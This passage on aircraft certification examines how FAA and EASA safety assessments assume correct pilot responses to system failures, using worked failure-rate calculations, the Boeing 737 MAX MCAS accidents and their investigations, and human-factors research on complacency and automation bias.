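If the crew can't carry out the action satisfactorily, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The specialists may need to confirm their judgement in a simulator or in flight when the situation is complex, but in simpler situations their judgement may be the only evidence.

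### Whether correct action counts as certain

The two authorities' guidance on crew action uses the same key wording. If specialists consider the indications recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the applicant may assume that the crew's response has been "satisfactorily accomplished". Neither authority assigns a correct response a probability of one, but the assumption has the same effect in a calculation because no other figure is entered.

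Both authorities tell applicants to assign a probability of one to the conditions the aeroplane is designed for. An assessor of an automatic landing system, for example, should usually assume that the aeroplane will meet low visibility. This assumption makes the analysis stricter because the applicant gets no credit for good weather, whereas treating the crew's performance as certain makes it more lenient.

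Nobody enters a smaller number because, according to both EASA and the FAA, quantitative assessments of crew error are "not currently considered feasible". Neither agency elaborates in those passages. The FAA's June 1988 circular, *AC 25.1309-1A*, did offer a basis for assuming success. The rule separately required a design that minimised hazardous crew errors, so an applicant that had met this requirement could assume that the crew would respond correctly. But applicants also showed compliance with that requirement qualitatively, so the assumption rested on another judgement, and a design that minimises errors still allows some.

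The 1988 circular described reasonable crew tasks as those for which applicants could take "full credit", and EASA still uses the phrase. The FAA has dropped it and now describes reasonable tasks as those that people can realistically be expected to perform correctly when required. Applicants may still take credit in quantitative assessments despite the more cautious-sounding wording, and the FAA hasn't provided a way to take partial credit.

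### Reaction times in flight tests

Response time is easier to quantify than reliability, and flight testing has long had a convention for it. Test pilots wait before correcting an autopilot malfunction, because they know it is coming and an immediate correction would make the aeroplane look safer than it is.

The test pilot's wait before recovering begins at the recognition point, when an ordinary airline pilot could be expected to notice, from the aeroplane's behaviour or a warning, that something is wrong. In climb, cruise and descent, the test pilot usually waits another three seconds before starting to recover. On an approach, when pilots are watching the flight path more closely, the usual wait is one second. The test team then checks how far the aeroplane has banked or pitched and how much height it has lost.

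A few seconds can make a large difference. If a fault rolls the aeroplane at 5 degrees per second, a three-second delay adds 15 degrees of bank, which is a fairly ordinary turn. A ten-second delay adds 50 degrees, which could be a serious upset.

The convention suits failures with an obvious remedy, such as an autopilot that suddenly banks the aeroplane. It is less suitable when pilots have to work out what has happened, because it is based on the assumption that they act at a fixed moment and do the right thing. The crew at Amsterdam had far longer than three seconds to notice the falling speed but didn't add power before the stick shaker went off.

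Pilot response became a much larger issue after the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, reviewed the recommendations that followed and treated response time as a separate major topic, alongside broader assumptions about flight crews (GAMA, 2023).

### What the FAA changed in 2024

The FAA's new rule took effect on 26 September 2024, and most of it concerns machines. The criteria it replaced dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were much less integrated. Engines, thrust reversers and other systems had separate safety criteria, and a hazard could be missed by all of them. The FAA made these criteria more consistent with each other and with EASA's. It also tightened the requirements for hidden failures. Applicants must now consider how system failures affect the aeroplane's structure, and the airworthiness limitations must include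 the maintenance tasks that the safety assessment depends on.

The changes to pilot credit are mainly in the circular. The FAA cancelled the 1988 version on 30 August 2024. In the new version, the FAA adds response time and the warnings described above, and tells applicants to consider the effects of overreliance on crews. It also treats the loss of an alert as a separate failure condition, which is major unless the applicant can show otherwise.

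The FAA's guidance on assumptions could matter more. The US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended better guidance to ensure that applicants identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology. The FAA now says that an applicant who can't validate a critical assumption should either build extra caution into the design or analysis, or show that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the uncertain figure. EASA has similar guidance. This would be a demanding test for assumptions about the crew, because many conclusions that take credit for the pilot depend almost entirely on that credit. But the guidance on crew action allows applicants to treat the crew's response as accomplished, and they will naturally prefer to rely on that.

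The rule applies to applicants for new approvals. When a manufacturer modifies an older type, the requirements depend partly on that type's certification basis. The applicant must at least assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment, and may simply state that the old assessment still applies. An old assumption about pilots can therefore carry over into a new version of an aeroplane.

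### The fuel fault in numbers

Suppose the fuel fault occurs 5 times per million flight hours and closing the valve always prevents the loss of the aeroplane. If the applicant takes full credit for the crew, it grades the fault major. The limit for major faults is about 10 per million flight hours, so the design passes at about half the limit.

Now suppose that some crews fail to act. The rate of catastrophe is the rate of the fault multiplied by the probability that the crew doesn't deal with it. If 1 crew in 100 fails:

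5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1/100 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This is 5 in 100 million, or fifty times the target for a catastrophic condition. The same equation gives the crew failure rate at which the design would just meet the target:

10⁻⁹ ÷ (5 × 10⁻⁶) = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000

The table also shows the expected losses in a fleet that flies 100 million hours, about the total for a thousand airliners over their working lives. The fault would occur 500 times in such a fleet.

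| Crews that fail to act | Catastrophes per flight hour | Compared with the target | Expected losses in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 times | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 times | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 times | 0.5 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | Equal | 0.1 |
| None | 0 | No contribution | 0 |

The example requires two valves to fail because no single failure may cause a catastrophic fault. If a single part could cause the fault, and the applicant graded it catastrophic, the design would be unacceptable however rare the failure and however good the crew, but the same part would be permissible if the applicant took credit for the pilot and graded the fault major. A judgement about the crew can therefore decide whether a rule applies, as well as how hard it is to meet.

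When a failure and the absence of its alert would together be catastrophic, the FAA requires that combination to be extremely improbable. For the fuel fault, this means the alert may fail on no more than about 1 occasion in 5,000. The applicant has to support that figure with an analysis of sensors, wiring and computers, but doesn't have to give a figure for pilot error, such as seeing the alert and closing the wrong valve.

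A fair objection to this comparison is that the one-in-a-billion figure was not meant to be compared with a probability that includes crew error. The FAA says that its probability values are for evaluating "statistically controllable" hazards and are not goals for the accident rate. It also says that the values, which go back to Concorde, remain acceptable because the safety achieved in service has been good. The design in the example complies with the rule even if 1 crew in 100 fails, but the five aeroplanes would still be lost, and the calculation would not have predicted those losses.

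### Should anyone put a number on crew error?

For decades, nuclear engineers have estimated the probability of human error with a set of methods called human reliability analysis. Their risk assessments include operators who have to start pumps, open valves and diagnose emergencies, because assuming these operators always succeed would leave out much of the risk.

In the classic method, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an analyst divides a task into steps and gives each an error probability. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress, training, equipment and the time available, and for how one mistake can make another more likely. A simpler method called SPAR-H starts with a failure probability of 1 in 100 for diagnosing a problem and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out an action. If there is barely enough time,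 the analyst multiplies the probability by ten.

For a task with both parts, the starting failure rate is about 1 in 90. If pilots failed as often as control-room operators, the fuel fault would miss its target by a factor of 55. With barely enough time for the task, the failure rate would rise to about 1 in 9. These figures come from power stations and should not be used to certify an aeroplane, but they give some idea of how ambitious 1 in 5,000 is.

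People who favour quantifying crew error argue that the present method already assumes a probability of failure of zero, which everybody knows is wrong. Even a rough figure, they say, would show which failures depend most on the crew, so engineers could work on those first. It would also distinguish a response that 1 crew in 50 misses from one that 1 in 50,000 misses, whereas a panel of specialists may pass both as recognisable. Equipment figures are not especially precise either. Both authorities admit that data on component failures are often too poor for accurate estimates, so they ask for caution and write "on the order of" beside the numbers.

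Critics reply that the probability of human error, unlike that of a worn bearing failing, depends on circumstances the analyst may not have imagined. ATHEANA, a later method for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, assumes that serious errors come from combinations of plant conditions and human factors that lead people astray. If that is right, an average error rate for "responds to fuel alert" can be badly misleading, because nearly every crew may succeed in one situation and fail in another. Researchers adapted the method to aviation, but to analyse past accidents and incidents.

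The critics also object to multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate, which assumes that the failures are independent. A fault that disables a system may also corrupt the information the pilots need to recognise it. Two pilots looking at the same misleading display aren't independent of each other either. Analysts can allow for such dependence, but the accuracy of the result then depends on their guess about how strong it is.

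Validation is perhaps the most damaging problem. An international study at the Halden simulator in Norway compared analysts' predictions with the performance of real nuclear crews in simulated emergencies. Different methods gave widely different probabilities for the same tasks, and a later American study found differences between teams using the same method. If two competent analysts can give 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 for the same response, an applicant has an incentive to hire the second. A poor number could also do harm by ending the discussion. At present, a panel that doubts the crew must ask for a change to the task or the system. If there were an official error rate, the applicant might ask for a better calculation instead.

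Industry has recently focused on a qualitative alternative. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a process in which human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers list the errors that a crew could make. They grade the severity of each error assuming no protection, identify what would prevent it or limit its effects, and then grade it again. When GAMA recommended creating such a method in 2023, sixteen years after Europe adopted 25.1302, it knew of no industry guidance on how to do this. The process has an advantage over testing because it can consider errors that are too rare to appear in a trial, or that a trial could provoke only by giving the pilots a hint. But it relies on experts' predictions, and GAMA accepts that tests with several pilots may still be necessary to find errors that the experts have missed.

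The critics have the stronger argument about prediction, because nobody has shown that an analyst can reliably tell a crew failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 5,000 before an aeroplane enters service. But the calculation that gave 1 in 5,000 for the fuel fault needs only the fault rate and the target, both of which the applicant already has. The specialists can then see how low a failure rate they are being asked to accept. Most people would readily agree that the crew will recognise an alert, but would hesitate to agree that fewer than 1 crew in 5,000 will get it wrong.

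Testing could not prove such a figure. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 crew in 5,000 will fail, an applicant would have to run about 15,000 unprepared crews through the fault without a failure. But even one failure in a small trial could cast serious doubt on the figure, because if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, the chance of any failure among twenty crews would be about 1 in 250.

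## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumed pilot response

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, minutes after leaving Jakarta. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, also minutes after take-off. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board. Both aeroplanes were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, a type the FAA had certified in March 2017. In each case, a false reading from one sensor triggered a flight control function that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered this malfunction in its safety assessment and had assumed that the pilots would respond correctly.

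### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software in the MAX's flight control computer. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS offset this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that also went out of balance at Nagoya. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns, then extended it to low speeds because the aeroplane's behaviour near the stall was unacceptable without it.

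The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident investigations. Its account of the original design, in NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), comes down to four steps:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps retracted, MCAS checked the angle of attack against a threshold that varied with speed.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
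3. Once the angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels. If the angle still read high five seconds after they had finished, MCAS began again.

In a real approach to a stall, the first stabiliser movement would lower the angle of attack and the cycle would end. But MCAS relied on one of the aeroplane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time and did not compare them. If that sensor was stuck at a high value, lowering the nose did not change the reading. MCAS then never moved the stabiliser back, and each time a pilot trimmed the nose up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

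One activation could move the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot who reversed only 2 degrees each time would be another 2 degrees out of trim after four activations.

### How Boeing graded the hazard

Boeing graded uncommanded MCAS operation as major in the normal flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres of ordinary flying), even for the largest movement MCAS could command. If Boeing had graded it as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have kept the company from making MCAS depend on one sensor.

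Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots, which it used for flight control systems on all its models:

- The crew would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve any heavy control forces, for instance by re-trimming.
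- The crew would follow the procedures they had memorised.

Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The third assumption came from a flight test guide, which used it to explain why heavy control forces after a failure count as short-lived. Boeing took this convention for classifying forces and used it to predict what airline pilots would do.

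The memorised procedure was for a runaway stabiliser. The crew hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, set two cutout switches to remove electric power from the trim, then turn a wheel by hand to adjust the stabiliser. Boeing expected crews to recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway. But when a sensor reading was false, MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts and stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches, so the movement may not have looked continuous.

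After the second accident, the FAA commissioned a review by a panel with 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, under a former NTSB chairman. The results are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel found that Boeing had apparently turned the flight test convention on reaction time into a design assumption. A pilot would take one second to recognise the malfunction and three to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move by:

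0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

A pilot could easily overcome that. But the panel found no studies to support the assumed four-second response time. It traced the three-second reaction time within it back at least to a 1968 circular on autopilots, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Applicants had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the usual figure without justifying it.

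The panel also questioned Boeing's calculation for a related MCAS failure. Boeing had graded the failure hazardous, which limits its probability to 1 in 10 million per hour. It had multiplied the failure rate by 1 in 1,000, the probability that the aeroplane would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour would meet the limit. The panel thought the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight test cases and should not have been used in that calculation.

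### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in an engineering simulator at the speed and for the length of time that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. In March 2016, when Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing left the hazard grade unchanged.

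The tests did not reproduce the cause of the malfunction. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to uncommanded MCAS operation whatever the reason for it, which seems a sensible way to cover many faults with one test. The simulations therefore left out the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, which also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings and sets off the stick shaker. The simulator pilots had one problem with clear symptoms, while the accident crews had several at once and had to work out which mattered.

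Boeing also had a warning that some pilots would react slowly. In its September 2020 final report on the MAX, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to uncommanded MCAS operation, a result he considered catastrophic. Boeing's internal documents put the typical reaction time at about four seconds and noted that taking more than ten seconds would be catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing didn't share this information with the FAA.

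If a failure goes from major to catastrophic within about six seconds, an applicant needs to know how many crews will take that long to respond. Neither a typical reaction time nor a single slow pilot is enough to estimate that.

### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker went off as the nose lifted for take-off, and the airspeed and altitude on his side disagreed with the first officer's. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aeroplane's altitude and, later, its speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back, MCAS pushed again, and they countered it again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive, then retracted them. In the next six minutes MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20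 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements, which they countered only partly.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right sensor's. The sequence below combines the NTSB's account with times from the preliminary Ethiopian report, measured from the sensor failure just after take-off.

| Time (min:s) | Alerts and aeroplane | Crew |
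|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's stick shaker starts and his airspeed and altitude read low. The master caution light, a general alert, comes on. | They continue the climb. |
| 1:16 | With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds. | The captain partly counters it with the trim switches. |
| 1:36 | MCAS activates again. | The captain counters this movement, but the aeroplane is still out of balance. They discuss the cutout switches and apparently use them. |
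| 2:36 | The overspeed warning sounds while the stick shaker is still warning of a stall. | They hold the nose up by pulling on the column. |
| 3:02 | The stabiliser is still too far nose-down. | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working. |
| 4:27 | Electric trim responds again, which suggests that the cutout switches are back on. | They make two brief nose-up trim inputs. |
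| 4:36 | MCAS activates for the last time and the nose drops. | They can't recover. |
| 4:59 | Impact. | |

The Ethiopian crew used the right switches about two minutes after the first alert, but before the aeroplane was back in balance. The hand-operated trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and imbalance increase, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that the force needed to turn it could become significant if a crew reacted more slowly than Boeing assumed. Boeing couldn't have discovered this in its engineering simulator, because the simulator's trim wheel did not reproduce the resistance.

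A third crew had met the fault on the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight and landed safely. The pilots countered several MCAS movements before they noticed that the aeroplane was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches, turned the trim back on, saw the problem return and switched the trim off for the rest of the flight. The crew worked through three checklists. A third pilot was in the cockpit, and the Indonesian investigators found that he had helped.

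### The NTSB's finding and the international review

Working from preliminary accident reports, the NTSB compared the three crews' responses with Boeing's assumptions and published its findings in September 2019. Each crew had responded differently, and none had responded as Boeing assumed. The NTSB found that Boeing's hazard assessment had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It also criticized the FAA, whose guidance let applicants assume a correct response without clear instructions on how to account for multiple alerts.

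The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked at why certification hadn't caught the problem. Boeing never identified MCAS as subject to 25.1302, the rule on equipment for the crew, so nobody designed a human factors test for it. The MAX's certification data listed the rule as applying to the whole aeroplane, but the panel found that Boeing had applied it only in part. The FAA had very few human factors experts on its certification staff.

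The way authorities certify modified aircraft was also partly responsible. For a new version of an existing type, the applicant examines each change and the areas it affects. MCAS was a change, but the angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the earlier 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the examination did not cover them. The panel recommended adding a third category, areas that affect a change. It also recommended analysing the aeroplane as a whole, including the flight crew and mechanics.

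Some people at Boeing and the FAA had only partial information about MCAS. Its description was spread over several documents, some of which did not mention that it had been extended to low speeds. Boeing had also removed it from the draft operating manual for crews. The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was therefore not fully aware of the function. The safety assessment relied on pilots to counter an MCAS malfunction, but the manual did not tell them that MCAS existed.

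### The FAA's estimate between the accidents

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. It described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, leaving the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The FAA then estimated the remaining risk with its standard method for aeroplanes already in service, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology.

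According to the House committee's report, the FAA projected in December 2018 that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime, with about 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the MAX keep flying with the directive in force while Boeing rewrote the software.

The estimate is a rare case of an authority putting a number on the crew, which neither EASA nor the FAA considers feasible in a safety assessment. If the calculation was roughly the number of malfunctions multiplied by the share of crews who fail, it implies about 1,500 malfunctions:

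15 ÷ 1/100 = 1,500

The projection depended heavily on the assumed rate of crew failure. With the same number of malfunctions, a failure rate of 1 crew in 10 would give 150 accidents. Three months after the estimate, the Ethiopian crew became the first known to face the malfunction with the directive in force, and they crashed. If 99 crews in 100 would have coped, the chance that the first would crash was 1 in 100. One flight can't establish the true rate, but this one made the FAA's figure hard to believe.

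Even the optimistic figure led to a projection of fifteen accidents, which nobody would have accepted in a new design. That projection was for an aeroplane left unfixed, and the FAA expected a fix, so the short-term risk was much lower. But the projection also meant that the malfunction had been wrongly classified as major, because a major condition is not supposed to destroy aeroplanes.

In 2022, a US National Academies committee that reviewed the method at Congress's request recommended that the FAA add human reliability analysis to it. This would at least require someone to explain the basis for a figure like 99 in 100.

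### Training and maintenance

Some people thought the attention to MCAS let the airlines off too lightly. William Langewiesche, a writer and former professional pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019 that poor airmanship had turned a manageable malfunction into two disasters. The stabiliser procedure was decades old, and the previous Lion Air crew had used it successfully without knowing about MCAS.

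The final Indonesian report, published in October 2019, supports part of this argument. It lists nine contributing factors. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the investigators couldn't confirm that mechanics had properly tested it after installation. The previous crew did not record the continuous stick shaker or their use of the stabiliser procedure, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about either. The accident crew were poor at managing their workload and communicating, and they had shown similar weaknesses in training.

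But the same list begins with incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond. According to the investigators, those assumptions and the incomplete review of cockpit alerts had led to the acceptance of a single sensor. They also cited the missing guidance on MCAS and a sensor-disagreement alert that did not work on this aeroplane because of a development error. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told the Senate that the Indonesian report repeated the NTSB's seven recommendations and added 25 more, some of them addressed to Lion Air.

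The Ethiopian investigators, reporting in December 2022, blamed the repeated nose-down movements from MCAS and gave little weight to the crew's actions. The NTSB and the French bureau, the BEA, objected. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had caused the movements, but said the crew could have recovered by managing the event according to existing procedures. It said they had left the engines at high power, and the growing speed made the aeroplane harder to control. The BEA also criticised the crew's actions and teamwork before MCAS first activated. The agencies also disagreed about the cause of the false sensor reading. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

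The safety assessment was flawed even though the critics are right that better maintenance would probably have prevented the Lion Air accident and better flying might have prevented both. An applicant has to assume that sensors will sometimes fail, whether because of a careless repair or a bird. The assessment also has to hold for the crews who will actually fly the aeroplane, including those with weak training records. The grade of major required that crews could be relied on to recover, so it is not enough that the Ethiopian crew could have done so.

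Training is also hard to blame when the manufacturer had left MCAS out of the manual. The factors may have differed in importance between the two accidents, and maintenance and communication mattered a great deal in the Lion Air case. But both accidents involved the dependence on one sensor and the assumption about how the crew would respond.

### What changed after the accidents

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with different software. MCAS now compares the two sensors, activates only once per high-angle-of-attack event, and can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots can't hold the nose up with the column. Pilots must also train for the malfunction in a simulator. Most of the improvement comes from relying less on the pilots, and training adds further protection.

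Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act requires safety assessments for significant design changes to consider the effects on the whole aeroplane and to use "realistic pilot response times", but it doesn't specify what those times are. Manufacturers must give the FAA the assumptions behind the assessment and disclose systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The act also ordered research into human factors in certification.

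The NTSB addressed all seven recommendations to the FAA, but some of the related actions in the right-hand column came from Congress, industry or other authorities.

| What the NTSB recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Make Boeing reassess the MAX with all possible alerts, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed | The FAA approved new software, procedures and training before the MAX returned |
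| Require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified airliners | The 2020 act covers significant design changes, but doesn't reopen every old assessment |
| Tell foreign authorities and encourage them to check their own processes | EASA wrote its own guidance on assumptions about crews |
| Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilot response | GAMA published a method for predicting crew errors in 2024, and a European standards group began drafting another document |
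| Put those methods into rules and guidance, and re-examine the existing assumptions | The FAA's 2024 circular added response time and warned against overreliance on crews, but still lets applicants treat the response as accomplished |
| Develop design standards for systems that help pilots diagnose failures and prioritise their actions | The 2020 act set out minimum alerting functions for new airliners |
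| Require such systems on airliners | The act made them a condition of certification from the end of 2022, but Congress later exempted two further MAX versions |

The exemption covered the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which were still awaiting certification when the deadline arrived. As conditions, Congress required Boeing to add another source of angle-of-attack data and give pilots a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and required airlines to fit these improvements to MAX aeroplanes already in service. There was a reasonable argument for the exemption, since pilots who move between versions of the 737 benefit from similar cockpits, but it let the new versions keep an older form of alerting.

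Progress on validation methods has been slow. GAMA's 2023 review of the MAX reports produced 15 recommendations for industry and regulators, according to its *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group*. In Europe, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2*, a standards subgroup on human factors in safety analysis, lists a draft called "Human Considerations for Functional Hazard Assessments" with a target publication date of 30 June 2026, nearly seven years after the NTSB asked for validated methods.

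### EASA's method for checking assumptions

EASA had reached a similar conclusion. In material quoted by the International Federation of Airworthiness, it said the MAX accidents had drawn attention to a gap between the crew behaviour that applicants assume and the behaviour that investigators observe. In a draft reported by FlightGlobal, it also said that most applicants did no systematic work to show that their assumptions were valid.

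The draft became a certification memorandum, a document in which EASA explains how it expects applicants to handle a particular subject. EASA's *Certification Memoranda Overview* (2024) lists the final version, "Flight Crew Human Factors Assumptions in Aircraft and System Safety Assessments", as published on 10 May 2023. It serves the European version of 25.1309. The elements of the draft, as FlightGlobal and the International Federation of Airworthiness' *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments* describe them, fit together in this order:

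1. **Find the credit.** The applicant goes through the failure conditions and identifies those whose severity grade depends on the crew.
2. **Describe the expected behaviour.** For each one, it sets out how the crew will recognise the failure, interpret it and respond. It also considers what new hazard a mistake could create.
3. **Decide how much scrutiny the assumption needs.** The memorandum provides criteria for this, so that a simple, familiar response doesn't require as much work as a difficult one.
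4. **Gather evidence.** The applicant uses an acceptable method to check whether crews will behave as expected.
5. **Correct the assessment.** If the evidence contradicts the assumption, the severity grade may be wrong, and with it the safety requirements for the system.

The applicant has to document the process so that an assessor can trace each assumption to the evidence for it.

The second step would have been the most useful for MCAS. Boeing's assessment dealt mainly with recognition and response, meaning that the pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and stop it. To explain how they would interpret the situation, Boeing would have had to start with what they could see and hear, then ask what else a false angle of attack would set off. The method doesn't guarantee that anybody would have asked, because an applicant who starts from "uncommanded stabiliser movement" without tracing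 its causes can complete every step and still omit the stick shaker.

In August 2024, EASA issued a memorandum on analysing reports from large aeroplanes already in service to determine whether human performance has revealed an unsafe condition. The Lion Air flight before the accident was an occurrence of this kind. Its crew needed several MCAS activations to find the right response, and the evidence was in the flight recorder when they landed, the night before the accident flight.

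## How reliably pilots catch machine errors

In its 2023 memorandum, EASA asks applicants for evidence that crews will behave as assumed in the safety assessment. For decades, psychologists have studied people who supervise automation, mostly in laboratories and flight simulators and occasionally from the spare seat in an airliner's cockpit.

Researchers distinguish complacency, which means checking reliable automation too little, from automation bias, which means relying on what the automation displays instead of looking for other information. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when a pilot misses a problem because there was no alert, and errors of commission, when a pilot follows a wrong alert despite evidence against it. Complacency and omission errors overlap, because a pilot who rarely checks will also miss problems that trigger no alert.

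### Watching a system that usually works

The best-known experiment on complacency used a simple flight task on a computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) recruited 24 non-specialist adults. Each had to keep a target centred with a joystick and manage the fuel in two tanks while an automatic routine detected and corrected faults on four gauges. A red light came on when the routine detected a fault. If it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key before it cleared.

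Sixteen faults occurred in every ten minutes. For half the participants, the automated routine caught the same number each time, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. After 40 minutes, people with the alternating routine were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with a consistent routine did far worse. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey give the averages as 82 and 33 per cent.

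Surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the consistent routine was good or poor. People stopped checking because its performance never changed. In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The people who were used to a consistent one improved but never caught up with the others.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, but only when people had other work. When watching the gauges was their only task, they very efficiently detected the faults that the automated routine missed, regardless of how the routine behaved. An earlier experiment in simulated air traffic control had also found no loss of detection when a computer helped people monitor the traffic. Boredom alone therefore does not explain the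 complacency, and competition for attention seems to matter more.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to calling this complacency. People with several tasks have to ration their attention, so it is reasonable for them to look least often at the task that seldom requires intervention. Even with an ideal schedule of checks, they will miss something. The 1992 experiment gives his view some support, because the researchers told participants to focus on the two manual tasks while supervising the third. But for a safety assessment, it hardly matters whether the person who missed the fault was careless.

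In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eye movements of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots during a simulated flight. The pilots looked at the basic flight instruments much more than at the displays of what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify the modes they had selected or to notice when a mode changed automatically.

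### A false fire warning

In the best-known test of automation bias in professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues showed a false engine-fire message to 25 pilots who flew airliners with computerised displays (*Automation Bias*, 1998). According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a 747-400. The researchers reminded them beforehand that five indicators of an engine fire were available besides the message on the alerting screen. When the false message appeared, almost all of them shut down the engine.

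Acting on the message alone was not necessarily foolish. Fire messages are usually worth obeying, an airliner can fly with one engine shut down, and a pilot who investigates every warning at length will be slow when the fire is real. But the pilots had said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to establish a fire. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" supporting signs that had never appeared. This makes it hard to believe they deliberately chose to act without checking.

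The flights also included automation failures that triggered no alert. The pilots missed about 55 per cent of these, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's review. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only by looking back through the results, so the difference may come from the kind of pilot who feels accountable rather than from the feeling itself.

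Every pilot in that experiment had the automation, so the experiment could not show whether they would have done better without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison with students in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students who monitored the instruments without an aid responded to 97 per cent of a set of events. Students with a very reliable but imperfect aid responded to only 59 per cent of the same events, which the aid failed to announce. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most of these students followed it, although other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

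Adding a second person to the cockpit did not solve the problem. When researchers compared two-person crews with people working alone, using both students and professional pilots, automation bias and the false memories of the engine fire persisted in the crews.

### Startle and surprise

A pilot who notices a failure still has to respond correctly, and failures often come without warning, which can startle or surprise the pilot. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and it can develop slowly and quietly. A study of both published by EASA warns that pilots may discard well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

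In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how eighteen airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator responded to events that included a stall, wind shear and an engine failure. The pilots responded consistently when the events came in the form familiar from training, but their responses were slower, more varied and less appropriate when the same kinds of event came unexpectedly. The researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

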